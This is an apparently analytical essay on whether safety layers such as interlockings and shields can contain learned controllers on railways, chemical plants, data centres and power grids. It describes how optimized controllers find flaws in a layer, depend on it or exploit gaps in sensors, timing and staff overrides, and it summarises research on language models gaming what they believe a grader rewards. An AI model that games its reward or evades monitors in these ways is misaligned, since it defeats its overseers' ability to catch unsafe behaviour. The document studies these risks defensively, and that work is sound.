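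Suppose that one request sequence in a million exposes a flaw in an interlocking. A dispatcher who sends 10,000 random sequences has a chance of

1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^10,000 ≈ 1%

of hitting it. Years of accident-free service are quite compatible with such a flaw.

A controller rewarded for hits can find the bad sequence one request at a time if each correct choice brings a small gain, such as a route that releases a few seconds early. Suppose the sequence consists of six requests, each chosen from ten possibilities. There are a million such sequences, but the controller has to try at most ten possibilities for each position. It therefore needs at most 60 attempts, and 10,000 are far more than enough.

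If the first five requests bring no gain, the controller has nothing to guide its search, and 10,000 attempts again have about a 1 per cent chance of finding the flaw, whatever the learning algorithm. But training in simulation can run to a billion sequences, and random trial alone would then hit the flaw about 1,000 times. Once the controller has earned a reward for the sequence, learning makes it more frequent, so a one-in-a-million event can become routine.

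A controller can learn to exploit a flaw in the safety layer without aiming at an accident, as long as the flaw saves time or energy in most cases where it doesn't cause one. Training won't steer the controller toward a flaw that brings no gain or is missing from the simulator. Developers can use the same kind of search to find flaws by connecting the simulator to the layer's actual software and rewarding a program for breaking the safety rules. They can then fix whatever it finds before the real controller goes into service.

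If a safety layer permits a little risk, a controller can also search for actions that are each acceptable alone but together exceed the limit. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) studies shields that should keep the total chance of disaster within a set limit. Suppose the limit is 50 per cent and a coin toss sends the system to one of two states, each with one safe action and one that leads to disaster. A controller that takes the dangerous action in only one state stays within the limit, but one that takes it in both is certain to end in disaster.

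The shield receives only the state that the coin picked. It has no information about what the controller would have done in the other state, so it must either block a controller that meets the limit or allow one that doesn't. Heck and colleagues prove that no shield of this kind can guarantee the limit without interfering with some acceptable controllers. They also show that a common type of shield, which evaluates each action separately, gives no guarantee about the total. If the risky actions also earn more reward, optimization favors combining them. An interlocking avoids this problem because its rules forbid every conflicting movement.

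### Controllers that come to rely on the layer

A controller trained behind a safety layer never experiences the accidents that the layer prevents, so it may never learn to avoid them. *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues, 2022) trained 880 controllers in simulation and tested them with their safety layers on and off. *CBF-RL* (Yang, Werner and colleagues, 2025) ran a similar test with a simulated robot that had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles. The table gives the share of successful runs for controllers trained behind a layer, including those that Hamilton and colleagues trained to dock a spacecraft.

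| Task | Penalty for interventions in training | Layer on | Layer removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Docking in two dimensions, Hamilton and colleagues | no | 92% | 34% |
| Docking in two dimensions, Hamilton and colleagues | yes | 73% | 46% |
| Docking in three dimensions, Hamilton and colleagues | no | 50% | 44% |
| Docking in three dimensions, Hamilton and colleagues | yes | 89% | 92% |
| Navigation, Yang and colleagues | no | 98.8% | 38.7% |
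| Navigation, Yang and colleagues | yes | 99.0% | 92.7% |

Hamilton and colleagues conclude that controllers "sometimes" become dependent on the safety layer. The same training produced dependence from some random starting points but not others, and controllers balancing a pendulum did equally well without the layer. Penalizing controllers when the layer intervened made dependence less likely but didn't rule it out.

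In the navigation task, a controller trained without a filter succeeded in 51.4 per cent of runs. The one trained with a filter and no penalty succeeded less often than that once the filter was removed. If a plant has to run for a while in degraded mode, without its safety layer, a controller trained behind that layer may therefore be a worse choice than one trained without it, and a conventional controller is probably better than either.

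The controller seems to learn mostly from the penalty. Yang and colleagues also trained a controller with the penalty but no filter, and it succeeded in 91.9 per cent of runs, almost the same as the 92.7 per cent for filter and penalty together. With random disturbances the gap was wider, 87.6 against 91.7 per cent. They wanted a robot that no longer needs a filter, and a humanoid robot did avoid obstacles and climb stairs without one. But a controller that fails in 7 per cent of simulated runs still needs an independent layer if a failure could kill someone.

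Training without a penalty produces so many interventions because the controller's reward depends only on what the plant does. When the filter replaces an unsafe command with a safe one, the controller earns the same reward as if it had issued the safe command itself, so it has no incentive to avoid triggering the filter.

However, the penalty can't replace the layer. Haroon and colleagues trained one set of controllers with only an adjustable penalty for unsafe steps. On the drone, even the best of these broke the safety limit on up to 35 per cent of steps, while the layer's hard override allowed no violations.

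A controller that relies on a safety layer also becomes tied to that particular layer. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026), which trains robots for a competitive game, reports that the robots learn to "cooperate with the filter", and stresses that the filter in use must be the same one as in training. If an operator updates the layer's software, the new layer may be just as safe, but the controller could trigger it far more often, so the operator would have to measure the demand rate again.

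### Evidence from models that pursue their score

Penalising interventions also carries a risk, because a controller can avoid the penalty either by staying safe or by preventing the layer from detecting unsafe behaviour. Hamilton and colleagues gave their controllers and layers complete information about the simulated system, so there were no sensor readings for a controller to distort. The best evidence that training can produce something like this evasion comes from language models.

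*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) examines versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a training run without safety training. The researchers wanted to know whether a version did what its developers intended or what it believed its grader would reward. The grader is the automatic process that scores a model's output, and their definition includes monitors used after training.

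When the grader rewards what the developers want, the two kinds of model behave identically. Højmark and colleagues therefore made two copies of each version and trained them further on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other learned the reverse. The researchers then gave each copy a coding task that it could finish only by breaking a promise.

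The late version broke its promise 87 per cent of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9 per cent when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40 and 24 per cent. More training of this kind had made the model much more responsive to what it believed the grader rewarded.

A controller that turns pressure readings into valve positions has no beliefs about graders, so these percentages provide little direct evidence about it. The finding matters more for controllers built on language models and for agents that can act in open-ended ways. But for any controller, tests with the layer switched on can't distinguish good behavior everywhere from good behavior only where the layer can detect violations. Højmark and colleagues could make the equivalent distinction only by changing what the model believed about its grader. For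 a plant controller, a similar test would be to disable one of the layer's sensors in simulation and see whether the controller starts to exploit the gap.

### Where the pressure goes when the logic is sound

Defenders of interlocks can answer much of this by pointing out that if the layer's logic is fully proved, it has no flaw for the controller to find. The Danish proof, for example, covers any sequence of requests, including one that a search would find, so making more attempts does not help the controller.

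*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves a general version of this. The paper defines a perfect filter as one that blocks every command that could lead out of the safe set and changes no others. Behind such a filter, a controller trained by any learning algorithm stays safe, both during training and afterwards. In the long run, the controller can still reach the best performance that any safe controller could. In experiments on standard simulated tasks, there were no safety violations during training, and final performance was at least as good as without a filter.

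The theorem assumes that a perfect filter exists, which is fair for the logic of a small junction but not for a whole railway. Even the shields in *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025), which allow for errors in perception, require a mathematical model of everything relevant to safety.

Littlewood and Rushby make the same distinction in their sums. For a controller that runs continuously under a monitor, they give the rate of dangerous failures as

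M + F_A × p_B

where F_A is the controller's own rate of dangerous failures and M is the rate of failures from anything that it shares with the monitor, such as sensors. A proof lowers p_B, but does nothing about M. They also argue that nobody should call a monitored property perfect, because it only stands in for the real event and does so better in some situations than in others.

In 1997, an American Airlines Airbus A300 was stalling and rolling violently. One of its monitors was specified to treat roll rates above 40 degrees a second as impossible, and so as a sign that the data connection had failed. The readings were real, but the monitor reset the connection, and the pilots' displays went blank while they were trying to recover the aircraft. Plausibility checks would have helped at Fort Totten, but they can go wrong in the extreme conditions where they matter most.

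If the logic is sound, an optimizing controller can still gain from weaknesses elsewhere:

- **Sensors.** A dispatcher that learns to send every train over the fastest track leaves the others to rust, and a track circuit on rusty rails may not detect a train.
- **Data.** Unusual traffic patterns can trigger restarts or reloads that programmers never expected, as on the Cambrian line.
- **Timing.** A controller can make use of the interval between two checks, or of a permission that is about to expire.
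- **Overrides.** A controller that keeps asking for movements the layer refuses can lead staff to assume that the equipment is faulty.

The evidence for this list is uneven. Accidents such as Fort Totten, Balasore and Bad Aibling show that these are the places where sound logic fails to protect people, but none involved a learned controller. The experiments with learned controllers show that optimized controllers push against the limits a layer sets and come to depend on it. Haroon and colleagues come closest to connecting the two kinds of evidence, because their controllers chose how long to wait before the next check and extended that interval as far as the reward and the layer allowed. None of the training experiments described here gave a controller a way to degrade a sensor, corrupt configuration data or wear down the staff, so they can't show how readily a controller would learn to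 do so.

Operators can limit the pressure without waiting for that evidence. If they stop the controller from learning once it enters service, the search for gaps ends and they can test a fixed program. Every retraining restarts the search, so the test results apply only to the version tested. Operators can also count interventions. A safety case that assumes one demand a year should state that figure as a condition of use, and the plant should return to its conventional controller when the count exceeds it.

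## Can a controller do harm while obeying the interlocking?

A dispatcher can bring a railway to a standstill while making only legal requests, because an interlocking blocks dangerous requests but doesn't ensure that trains keep moving.

The interlocking's rules are safety properties, which are requirements that nothing bad ever happens. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) defines these properties by their "bad prefixes", which are finite records of events after which the property is permanently broken. For example, a bad prefix might end with a second train entering an occupied section.

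A liveness property states that something good eventually happens, for example that every train reaches its destination. No finite record can show that it has been violated, because a train that has waited three hours might still arrive. If every train stayed stopped forever, the railway would satisfy all of the interlocking's safety properties but violate this liveness property.

Adding a deadline turns a liveness property into a safety property. "Every train arrives within two hours" is a safety property because a record can show that a train was late. But an interlocking couldn't enforce it, because it works by refusing movements, which can't make a broken-down train arrive.

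### A deadlock on a single line

Suppose a single-track line runs east from a passing loop (two parallel tracks) to a station. Signals divide the line into section E1, next to the loop, and section E2, next to the station. Eastbound train A is in the loop, and westbound train B is at the station.

1. The dispatcher requests a route for A into E1. The section is empty and no conflicting route is in place, so the signal clears and A moves up to the end of E1.
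2. The dispatcher requests a route for B into E2. This section is empty too, so B moves up to the end of E2.
3. A now needs E2, where B is standing, and B needs E1, where A is standing. The interlocking refuses both requests, however often the dispatcher repeats them.

The interlocking worked correctly, and its refusals in step 3 prevent a head-on collision. The dispatcher should have kept A in the loop until B had arrived on the other track. Now somebody has to back up one of the trains, which usually requires a special procedure that carries the risks of degraded mode.

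Many interlockings prevent this deadlock by locking the whole single line for one direction at a time. But trains can still deadlock if two eastbound trains fill both tracks of the loop while B travels west along the empty line. The direction lock permits this because nothing is moving the other way. When B reaches the loop, it needs one of the loop tracks, and the trains in the loop need the line that B is standing on. To prevent this, a rule must account for how many trains are in the loop and where they are going next.

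### Checking that trains can always move

Mazzanti, Ferrari and Spagnolo (2016), in *Experiments in Formal Modelling of a Deadlock Avoidance Algorithm*, verified a rule of this kind for a metro's traffic supervision system. In their model, eight trains each follow their own list of seven stopping points across a layout with two overlapping rings of eight points where trains can jam. If eight trains fill a ring, each waits for the one ahead and none can move, but with seven, one can move into the gap.

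The supervision system therefore counts the trains in each ring. It lets a train advance only if the next point is free and neither count would go above seven. A model checker checked all of the roughly 1.6 million possible states and confirmed that all eight trains eventually arrive, whatever order they move in. The fastest run took 28 seconds. Raising the limit from seven to eight brings the deadlocks back.

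For another model checker, NuSMV, Mazzanti and colleagues at first had to add a condition that every train keeps getting turns. Without it, the model included runs in which one train got every turn forever, so the others never moved and the property was false. A learned dispatcher is not guaranteed to meet that condition. It could obey the limit of seven but never request a route for one particular train, leaving that train standing indefinitely.

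The limit is a safety property, so a layer can enforce it by refusing movements. This keeps a way forward open, but the layer can't make the dispatcher take it.

Because a deadlock only delays trains, railways usually leave its avoidance to traffic supervision, outside the functions with a high safety integrity level (SIL). The verification tools were also less trusted: in *Ten Diverse Formal Models for a CBTC Automatic Train Supervision System*, Mazzanti and Ferrari (2018) modelled the same layout in ten tools, none of them qualified for the highest integrity levels. Agreement between several tools gives more confidence than a result from one. The tools have since improved, and ter Beek and colleagues describe SafeProver, a model checker certified to SIL 4.

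### Learned dispatchers in simulation

A dispatcher must avoid deadlock and also get trains to their destinations quickly after a disruption. Finding the best solution can take enormously longer as the number of trains grows, so railways became interested in learned dispatchers. *Flatland-RL* (Mohanty, Nygren and Laurent, 2020) describes a simulator that the Swiss railway SBB and the competition platform AIcrowd built to test them.

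Flatland is a grid of track on which each train has to reach a target station. Trains can't reverse, so two that meet head-on are stuck for the rest of the run. They also break down at random for 20 to 50 time steps. Laurent, Watson and colleagues (2021), in *Flatland Competition 2020*, report on the contest that SBB, Deutsche Bahn and the French railway SNCF sponsored that year. Apart from a small bonus when every train arrived, the score for one simulated railway was

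s = 1 − (average time to arrive)/(time limit)

where a train that never arrived counted as taking the full time limit. Teams had eight hours to solve as many railways as they could, and their scores added up.

| Team | Method | Total score | Trains that arrived | Railways attempted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An_Old_Driver | planning | 297.5 | 98.6% | 363 |
| JBR_HSE | reinforcement learning | 214.2 | 78.5% | 336 |
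| Netcetera | reinforcement learning | 181.5 | 88.1% | 229 |
| MARMot-Lab-NUS | reinforcement learning | 127.9 | 66.4% | 230 |

The winning program planned a path for each train in order of priority, avoiding the paths it had already planned. It then repeatedly replanned small groups of trains and kept any improvement. After a breakdown, it could hold trains back so that they still passed each place in the planned order, which guarantees that every train eventually arrives.

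The learned controllers had no such guarantee. Their trains mostly made decisions from local information, and one deadlock could spread as more trains queued behind it. Training could also go wrong in a way that no safety rule would detect. Laurent and colleagues warn that if penalties for unwanted behaviour are too harsh, trains can learn never to enter the grid.

Learned dispatchers have since outperformed that planner in at least one setting. In *Towards Autonomous Railway Operations*, Castagna, Zahlner and colleagues (2026) trained one neural network to decide when each train departs and another to choose its path. Both networks learned by imitating a search program, so the method combines planning and learning. They tested it on 50 random railways at each of five levels, with 7 to 80 trains.

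With few trains, the 2020 winner's planner still got the most to their destinations, but the learned dispatcher did better in heavier traffic. In the heaviest traffic, about half of its 80 trains arrived, and no more than four on average ended up in a deadlock. It achieved this partly by keeping trains out of the network, sometimes until they no longer had time to complete their journeys. The test also put the planner at a disadvantage because all trains ran at the same speed, so about 64 competed for track at once, compared with 46 under the mixed speeds the planner was designed for.

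Deutsche Bahn has tested a learned dispatcher on a more realistic model. Digitale Schiene Deutschland's *Towards a Holistic Traffic Management System with Multi-Agent AI* (2025) describes simulations of the network around Magdeburg that include the safety system's limits. The success rate was 100 per cent at a single busy station and 94 per cent in the wider area, with up to 41 trains and unexpected disruptions. Each schedule took less than 30 seconds to compute, whereas classical methods needed over an hour for 35 trains.

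The EU project AI4REALNET, which funded Castagna and colleagues' work, studies AI for railways, power grids and air traffic control. ZHAW's *Improving the trustworthiness of critical systems with AI* lists SBB and Deutsche Bahn among the partners. According to CORDIS's *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation*, the project covers full human control, people and AI learning from each other, and full control by AI. By September 2025 it had defined 62 performance measures and 12 test scenarios, and had built programs that simulate failures and cyberattacks. The tests run in simulators, and the railway tests use Flatland.

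### Trials on working railways

The dispatching systems in live use on railways are more cautious. DB InfraGO, which runs Germany's main rail network, is piloting an assistant called ADA-PMB that recommends changes to the order of trains or to the track they use. Zieger and Richta (2025), in *DB InfraGO's Automated Dispatching Assistant ADA-PMB*, list six areas where it was active, each with 500 to 2,200 train journeys a day.

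ADA-PMB relies mainly on mathematical optimization. It has 60 seconds to search for the plan with the smallest total delay at passenger stops, taking account of train priorities. It uses a plan only if it can prove that the plan is within 10 per cent of the best possible. It can finish in time because each area is limited in size and the plan often covers only the next 20 minutes.

Machine learning plays a small part in this. A trained model predicts speed profiles for some trains and passes them to the optimizer as hints, which the optimizer can ignore. A bad hint can waste time, but it can't make the optimizer accept a plan that breaks its constraints.

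A dispatcher who decides to follow a recommendation phones the signal setter, who is responsible for safety in that area. If the signal setter agrees, the request goes to the interlocking, which checks it like any other. Trackopedia's *DB InfraGO deploys AI-based scheduling assistant ADA-PMB* reports that the system now covers four regions with dense traffic and should be built into the dispatchers' normal workstations by the end of 2027. That would remove most of the phone calls. Currently, staff leave recommendations unused at their busiest times because of these calls. Dispatchers and signal setters would still have to accept each recommendation.

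Other European projects also focus on supporting staff. Europe's Rail's *Artificial Intelligence and Automation Take Centre Stage at the Real-Time Intelligence Event* (2026) describes demonstrations of AI that detects conflicts between trains for dispatchers. Systems like these provide little evidence about a learned controller that sends requests directly to an interlocking, because here staff filter the requests first.

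### Harms that no signalling rule covers

The best-documented harm from poor dispatching that the interlocking permits is delay that spreads. Zieger and Richta report that delays spread quickly and widely through Germany's busiest lines because the timetable has little slack.

Suppose trains pass a junction every 4 minutes and need at least 3 minutes between them, which leaves a buffer of 1 minute. If one train is 5 minutes late, the next four are 4, 3, 2 and 1 minutes late, which makes 15 minutes in total. For an initial delay d and a buffer b that divides it evenly, the total is

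d(d + b)/(2b)

A controller that optimizes for capacity might instead run a train every 3.5 minutes. This raises traffic from 15 to about 17 trains an hour but halves the buffer. The interlocking permits both timetables, but with the shorter buffer the same 5-minute delay affects ten trains, for a total of 27.5 minutes.

The amount of harm also depends on how the controller counts delay. Holding a train with 500 passengers for 2 minutes to save 3 minutes for a train with 10 passengers reduces total train delay by a minute, but it adds 1,000 minutes of passenger delay and saves only 30. Deutsche Bahn's *KI in der Disposition für eine modernere Bahn* (2024) describes one tool, ADA-PMB, for punctuality across the network and another, KI Dispo, for passengers' punctuality.

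A dispatcher could also favour one train company over another without breaking a signalling rule, although DB InfraGO has a legal duty to treat them equally. Zieger and Richta rejected a purely learned dispatcher largely because it is hard to explain why such a system chose a particular solution or to prove that the solution was the best. Germany's network regulator is responsible for checking that ADA-PMB is neutral.

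### What it costs to add more rules

One remedy is to add rules against these harms to the safety layer. A rule against deadlock is the most promising, because engineers already know how to express it as a limit on the number of trains. But even this rule needs information that an interlocking doesn't normally have.

To apply the limit of seven, Mazzanti and colleagues' system needs every train's planned path and a table of where that train enters and leaves each ring. These tables would change with every new timetable or diversion, whereas an interlocking's configuration data change when somebody alters the track or signalling. If a learned dispatcher chose the diversions, it would also supply some of the data that the layer used to check it.

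Deadlock is also harder to rule out by proof. SafeCap can check each update of an interlocking program separately, but whether trains can block each other depends on the positions and planned routes of all the trains together. Mazzanti and Ferrari had to divide their full model into three parts to make it checkable, and the layout with eight trains was only one of those parts. Engineers also have to show that they have found every place where a deadlock could occur.

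Additional rules can also stop trains that could safely proceed. Mazzanti, Spagnolo and Ferrari (2014), in *Deadlock avoidance in train scheduling*, therefore checked both that no deadlock could occur and that the system never held a train unnecessarily. The Flatland winners' rule for keeping trains in order after a breakdown guaranteed arrival but sometimes stopped trains unnecessarily. Replanning the affected trains instead raised the total score by about 1 per cent, from 289.1 to 291.9.

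Safety layers can hold trains back much more when each train has its own. Suppose either of two trains could take the last free place in a ring, but not both. If each layer permits only movements that are safe whatever the other train does, neither train can go. Adalat and colleagues solve this with contracts, which are sets of guarantees that a program verifies together in advance. If the contract requires the second train's layer to hold that train, the first train's layer can let the first train proceed.

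They tested the method in six simulated environments, including Flatland, where the rule was that no train may ever become deadlocked. In Flatland and two others, ordinary separate layers worked, but contracts gave better results. In the other three, no set of ordinary separate layers could enforce the full rule. A conventional interlocking avoids this problem because one system handles all requests for an area and can grant the first while refusing the second.

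If a rule inside the interlocking often stopped trains needlessly, staff would also use the override more. For railways, it makes more sense to put rules about progress in a separate layer between the dispatcher and the interlocking, as the metro supervision system does. The interlocking then stays small enough to prove correct, and a fault in the additional layer can delay trains but can't clear a conflicting route. Besides refusing requests, the layer could hand control to a conventional dispatching program if any train had waited longer than a set time, which would deal with a learned dispatcher that ignored a train. The layer could have a lower SIL than the interlocking as long as a standstill only delays passengers.

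## Does the method work where stopping is not safe?

A railway interlocking can refuse any movement because trains at a stand are in a safe state. Many other kinds of infrastructure have to keep running, and people can come to harm if a city's water pumps or power lines stop. Three questions decide how much of the railway method carries over to another sector:

- Is there a safe state, and can the system reach it in time?
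- Can engineers write the danger as a short rule, such as "the pressure never exceeds 10 bar"?
- Is the safety equipment separate from the controller?

| Sector | Safe state? | Short rule? | Separate safety equipment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process plants | usually, a shutdown | yes, limits on level, pressure or temperature | yes, as the normal design |
| Data-centre cooling | no, but conventional control can take over | yes, limits on temperature | partly |
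| Power grids | for one device, but not for the grid | for one device, but not for the grid | yes, device by device |
| Nuclear reactors | only if cooling continues | yes, for starting a shutdown | yes, by regulation |

### Process plants

Refineries, chemical works and fuel depots come closest to the railway model. IEC's *Functional safety* (2017), known as IEC 61511, is the international standard for their safety equipment. It distinguishes the basic process control system, which keeps level, pressure, temperature and flow near their targets, from the safety instrumented system, which trips the plant (shuts down part or all of it) when a measurement crosses a limit. Each safety function has a sensor, some logic and a final element, usually a valve.

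Under the standard, engineers also can't assume that an ordinary control system will have fewer than 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour, or about one in 11 years, unless they build it to the same standard. A SIL 2 safety function fails on at most one demand in 100, so if the control system fails once in 11 years, adding the function should keep accidents to less than one in about 1,100 years.

This allows for a learned controller that goes wrong about once a decade, but not for one that needs the safety function every month.

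The main reason for separating the control and safety systems is to keep one fault from disabling both. HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, also recommends using different technologies, such as relief valves, and keeping power, other utilities and maintenance independent. A spring-loaded relief valve opens when the pressure is high enough to lift it, so false data from a learned controller can't affect it. Suppliers now often integrate control and safety systems, though, so buyers have to check that shared networks and workstations don't undo the separation. Attackers have also targeted safety controllers, so these need their own protection against intrusion.

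### The switch at Buncefield

Separate equipment helps only if it works. On the night of 10 December 2005, Tank 912 at the Buncefield fuel depot in Hertfordshire, England, was filling with petrol. The COMAH Competent Authority's *Buncefield*, the official account by Britain's regulators for major accident hazards, describes two level controls on the tank. A gauge with three alarms showed staff the level, and an independent switch was supposed to stop the filling if the level rose too high.

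The gauge stuck at 03:05. All three alarms used its reading, so none sounded, and the staff usually waited for an alarm before acting. The independent switch did not respond either. Petrol overflowed from 05:37, and a cloud of vapour spread to about 360 metres across. It exploded just after 06:01, probably because of a spark from a firewater pump. The explosion injured more than 40 people, and the fire burned for five days. Nobody died, but few people were on the neighbouring industrial estate that early on a Sunday.

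The switch had a test lever, which had to be padlocked in its working position after testing. The supplier had not made this clear, and the installers seem to have thought the padlock was only there to prevent tampering. They left it off, so after a test the lever could stay in, or fall into, a position where the switch could not work.

The formula for hidden failures, λT/2, assumes that a test finds any fault and that staff then repair it. At Buncefield the test itself could disable the switch, so testing it more often would not have helped.

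The gauge had already stuck at least 14 times in just over three months. The level in a tank that takes in more than 500 cubic metres an hour can't stay the same, so the gauge's software could have raised an alarm when the level didn't change as expected. Staff had not set up this check properly for Tank 912. According to IChemE, the professional body for chemical engineers, the depot had also run tanks for months without working independent switches.

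HSE's *Buncefield response* records that five companies were convicted and had to pay almost £10 million in fines and costs. A learned controller would have depended on the same stuck gauge and dead switch, and would have been less likely than a person to detect the petrol by smell.

### A learned controller at a chemical plant

Since 2022, a controller trained by reinforcement learning has run part of a chemical plant at Yokkaichi in Japan, with the plant's conventional protection still in place. The plant, formerly owned by JSR and now by ENEOS Materials, makes butadiene for synthetic rubber. The controller operates two valves on a distillation column, which separates liquids by their boiling points. It has to keep the liquid level steady and use as much waste heat as possible to reduce the steam the column needs.

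Conventional automation had not managed this, and operators were adjusting the valves by hand about every 15 minutes. Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* describes how the company handed the work over:

1. Engineers built a simulator of the plant and trained the controller on it.
2. They compared its decisions with plant data and their own knowledge, and retrained it if they couldn't explain its behaviour.
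3. For six months, operators reviewed its recommendations and typed in the ones they accepted.
4. The controller then took over the valves, within fixed limits on its commands. The existing alarms and interlocks stayed active, and operators could switch it off.

Yokogawa (2022), the supplier, reports that the controller ran the column for 35 days in the first direct test. Yokogawa (2023) reports that over the following year the controller kept working as outside temperatures varied by about 40°C, and that it used 40 per cent less steam than manual control. By 2026 it had been in routine use for more than four years, and an ENEOS manager reported no problems caused by the model.

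In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, plant staff recall that operators phoned during the 35 days to ask whether they could stop the AI, because it was moving the valves in ways they had never thought of. The operators have since become comfortable with it, which makes the controller easier to run but may also make them slower to step in when an unusual move is a mistake.

All these accounts come from the two companies or from coverage that Yokogawa sponsored, and none gives how many times the interlocks had to act. Four years is about 35,000 hours. If the controller had run throughout without a dangerous failure, we could conclude with 99 per cent confidence only that such failures happen less than about once in ten months (4.6/35,000 per hour). Demonstrating a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour, the best that IEC 61511 lets engineers assume for an ordinary control system, would take 52 years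 without such a failure. The trial is good evidence that learned control can save energy behind a conventional safety system, but it provides little evidence of how well that safety system would cope with a bad controller.

### Cooling a data centre

Google's data centres, an earlier case, could not stop cooling because the servers would overheat. The fallback therefore has to be another controller that keeps the cooling running, as in the Simplex design.

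In 2016 Google's AI laboratory DeepMind built a system that recommended cooling settings to staff. In 2018 it let a new version control the cooling directly. Every five minutes, neural networks in the cloud took readings from thousands of sensors and predicted how different settings would affect energy use. The system discarded any action that it was not confident about, and two checks followed:

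1. In the cloud, software compared the chosen action with a list of limits that the data centre's operators had written.
2. At the data centre, the local control system checked the instruction again, against its own limits.

The local check matters more for safety because it still works if the cloud software is faulty or somebody tampers with the instruction in transit. But if the operators have misunderstood how the building behaves, both sets of limits may contain the same mistake. Staff could turn off AI control at any time, and the local system then returned to its conventional rules.

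DeepMind reported average energy savings of about 30 per cent after some months. It had deliberately kept the system within a narrower range than the equipment allowed, accepting smaller savings. In 2022 its researchers reported that trials with the cooling company Trane had saved about 9 and 13 per cent in two other commercial buildings. The method has therefore worked outside Google, but most failures in this field damage equipment or interrupt a service rather than kill people.

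### Disconnections that add up to a blackout

Power grids have to match supply and demand from one second to the next. Their main protection is a set of relays, each of which measures the voltage or current at one device and disconnects it when the reading crosses a limit. For a transformer or a solar farm, disconnection is a safe state. The rule is short, and the relay is separate from the device's normal controls. A single relay does as well as an interlocking on all three questions.

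On 28 April 2025, Spain and Portugal lost power completely. *28 April 2025 Blackout*, by ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission operators, calls it the most severe blackout in Europe in more than 20 years. It was also the first time in continental Europe that rising voltage and a cascade of generator disconnections led to a blackout.

The cause had to do with reactive power, which flows back and forth in an alternating-current grid without doing useful work. Equipment that absorbs reactive power lowers the voltage, and equipment that supplies it raises the voltage. Many Spanish wind and solar plants absorbed it in a fixed proportion to their output:

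Q = k × P

where P is the plant's output, Q is the reactive power it absorbs and k is constant. With k = 0.2, a plant producing 100 MW absorbs 20 units of reactive power (megavars). If its output falls to 50 MW, it absorbs only 10, even if the voltage is already too high. If a relay disconnects the plant, it absorbs none, and the voltage rises for every plant nearby.

Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* gives the sequence from the final report by ENTSO-E's expert panel:

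| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:03–12:22 | Power flows oscillate twice. Operators calm them by cutting exports and reconnecting lines, which also raises the voltage. |
| From 12:32:00 | Large wind and solar plants reduce their output by about 500 MW, and the voltage climbs. |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada trips, disconnecting 355 MW. |
| 12:33:16 | Another 727 MW disconnects near Badajoz. |
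| 12:33:17–12:33:18 | Another 928 MW disconnects across several regions. |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal start to lose synchronism with the rest of Europe. |
| 12:33:21–12:33:24 | The last links to France disconnect, and the grid collapses. |

In a simple example with invented figures, three plants are set to disconnect at 435, 437 and 439 kV, and each disconnection raises the voltage by 3 kV. If the voltage reaches 435 kV, the first plant disconnects and the voltage rises to 438 kV. The second plant then disconnects, which raises the voltage to 441 kV and disconnects the third. If each disconnection raised the voltage by only 1 kV, the cascade would stop after the first plant, at 436 kV. These two cases can't be distinguished from any single relay's own reading, because the difference depends on the other plants and the lines between them.

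After the collapse, every relay's rule was satisfied because no disconnected device was exposed to a dangerous voltage. The rules protected the equipment, but none required the grid to keep supplying electricity.

### Why the grid's defences did not stop it

Spain had a margin of at most 5 kV between normal operation and disconnection. Its rules allowed up to 435 kV on the main grid, while generators had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on their age. Most of Europe keeps this part of the grid below 420 kV.

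Some relays also disconnected plants too early. The panel found that some were set to trip below the required voltage, and some tripped instantly instead of waiting for a brief spike to pass. But these errors may explain only part of the cascade. T&D World's *The Iberian Outage* reports that the panel could not determine what caused most of the trips in the last half minute. EPRI, an electricity research institute, notes that overvoltage had already been frequently disconnecting generators and customers, and considers this a symptom of a wider voltage control problem.

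Spain and Portugal also had automatic schemes that disconnect customers in an emergency. According to ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), these schemes activated but could not stop the blackout. They were designed mainly for a shortage of generation, which makes the grid's frequency fall. Cutting demand helps with a shortage, but it also reduces the load on the lines, which tends to raise the voltage. A safety layer can make one danger worse while responding correctly to another.

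Shunt reactors, which are large coils that absorb reactive power, were available to lower the voltage, but only about 58 per cent of their capacity was connected at 12:32. Operators had disconnected some of them minutes earlier, when the oscillations lowered the voltage. They had to reconnect these reactors by hand and ran out of time.

The panel's simulations indicate that a larger reserve of reactive power could have prevented the cascade. The panel recommends switching reactors automatically, making generators respond to the voltage, and checking relay settings. Most of these measures work by acting in time rather than by refusing commands.

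Three weeks later, on 18 May, high voltage also caused a blackout in North Macedonia. ENTSO-E (2026) found that the operator had been running the grid above its 420 kV limit. All the transformers between the 400 kV and 110 kV networks tripped, which separated the two networks and cut off the country's supply.

### What learned control could do on a grid

The panel did not list a learned controller among the causes. Grid operators use machine learning mainly to forecast demand, wind and sunshine, and to advise control-room staff. RTE, the French transmission operator, has run competitions since 2019 in which learned controllers reroute power on a simulated grid, and the EU project AI4REALNET continues this kind of work. A learned controller is easier to introduce on a single battery or solar farm, because a relay still protects the device.

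Devices that are each well protected can still endanger the grid together. Suppose a thousand 1 MW batteries run the same learned program, and all stop supplying power when the price drops. The grid loses 1,000 MW at once, twice the reduction that accompanied the voltage rise in Spain, even though every battery followed its safety rules.

A simple rule could limit part of this danger. If each battery may change its output by at most 10 per cent of its capacity per minute, the thousand batteries together can change by at most 100 MW per minute. A small layer in each battery could enforce this limit without information about the others. The panel likewise recommends smoothing out rapid changes in power. A rate limit would give operators and automatic equipment more time to respond, though it would not by itself prevent a voltage collapse.

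A layer for the whole grid would be much harder to build. It might have to decide whether to keep a transformer connected at a voltage that could damage it, because disconnecting it could start a cascade. That decision would require reliable data from the whole network within a second or so. On the day of the blackout, operators could not observe most rooftop solar systems, and many of these disconnected as the voltage rose.

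### Nuclear power

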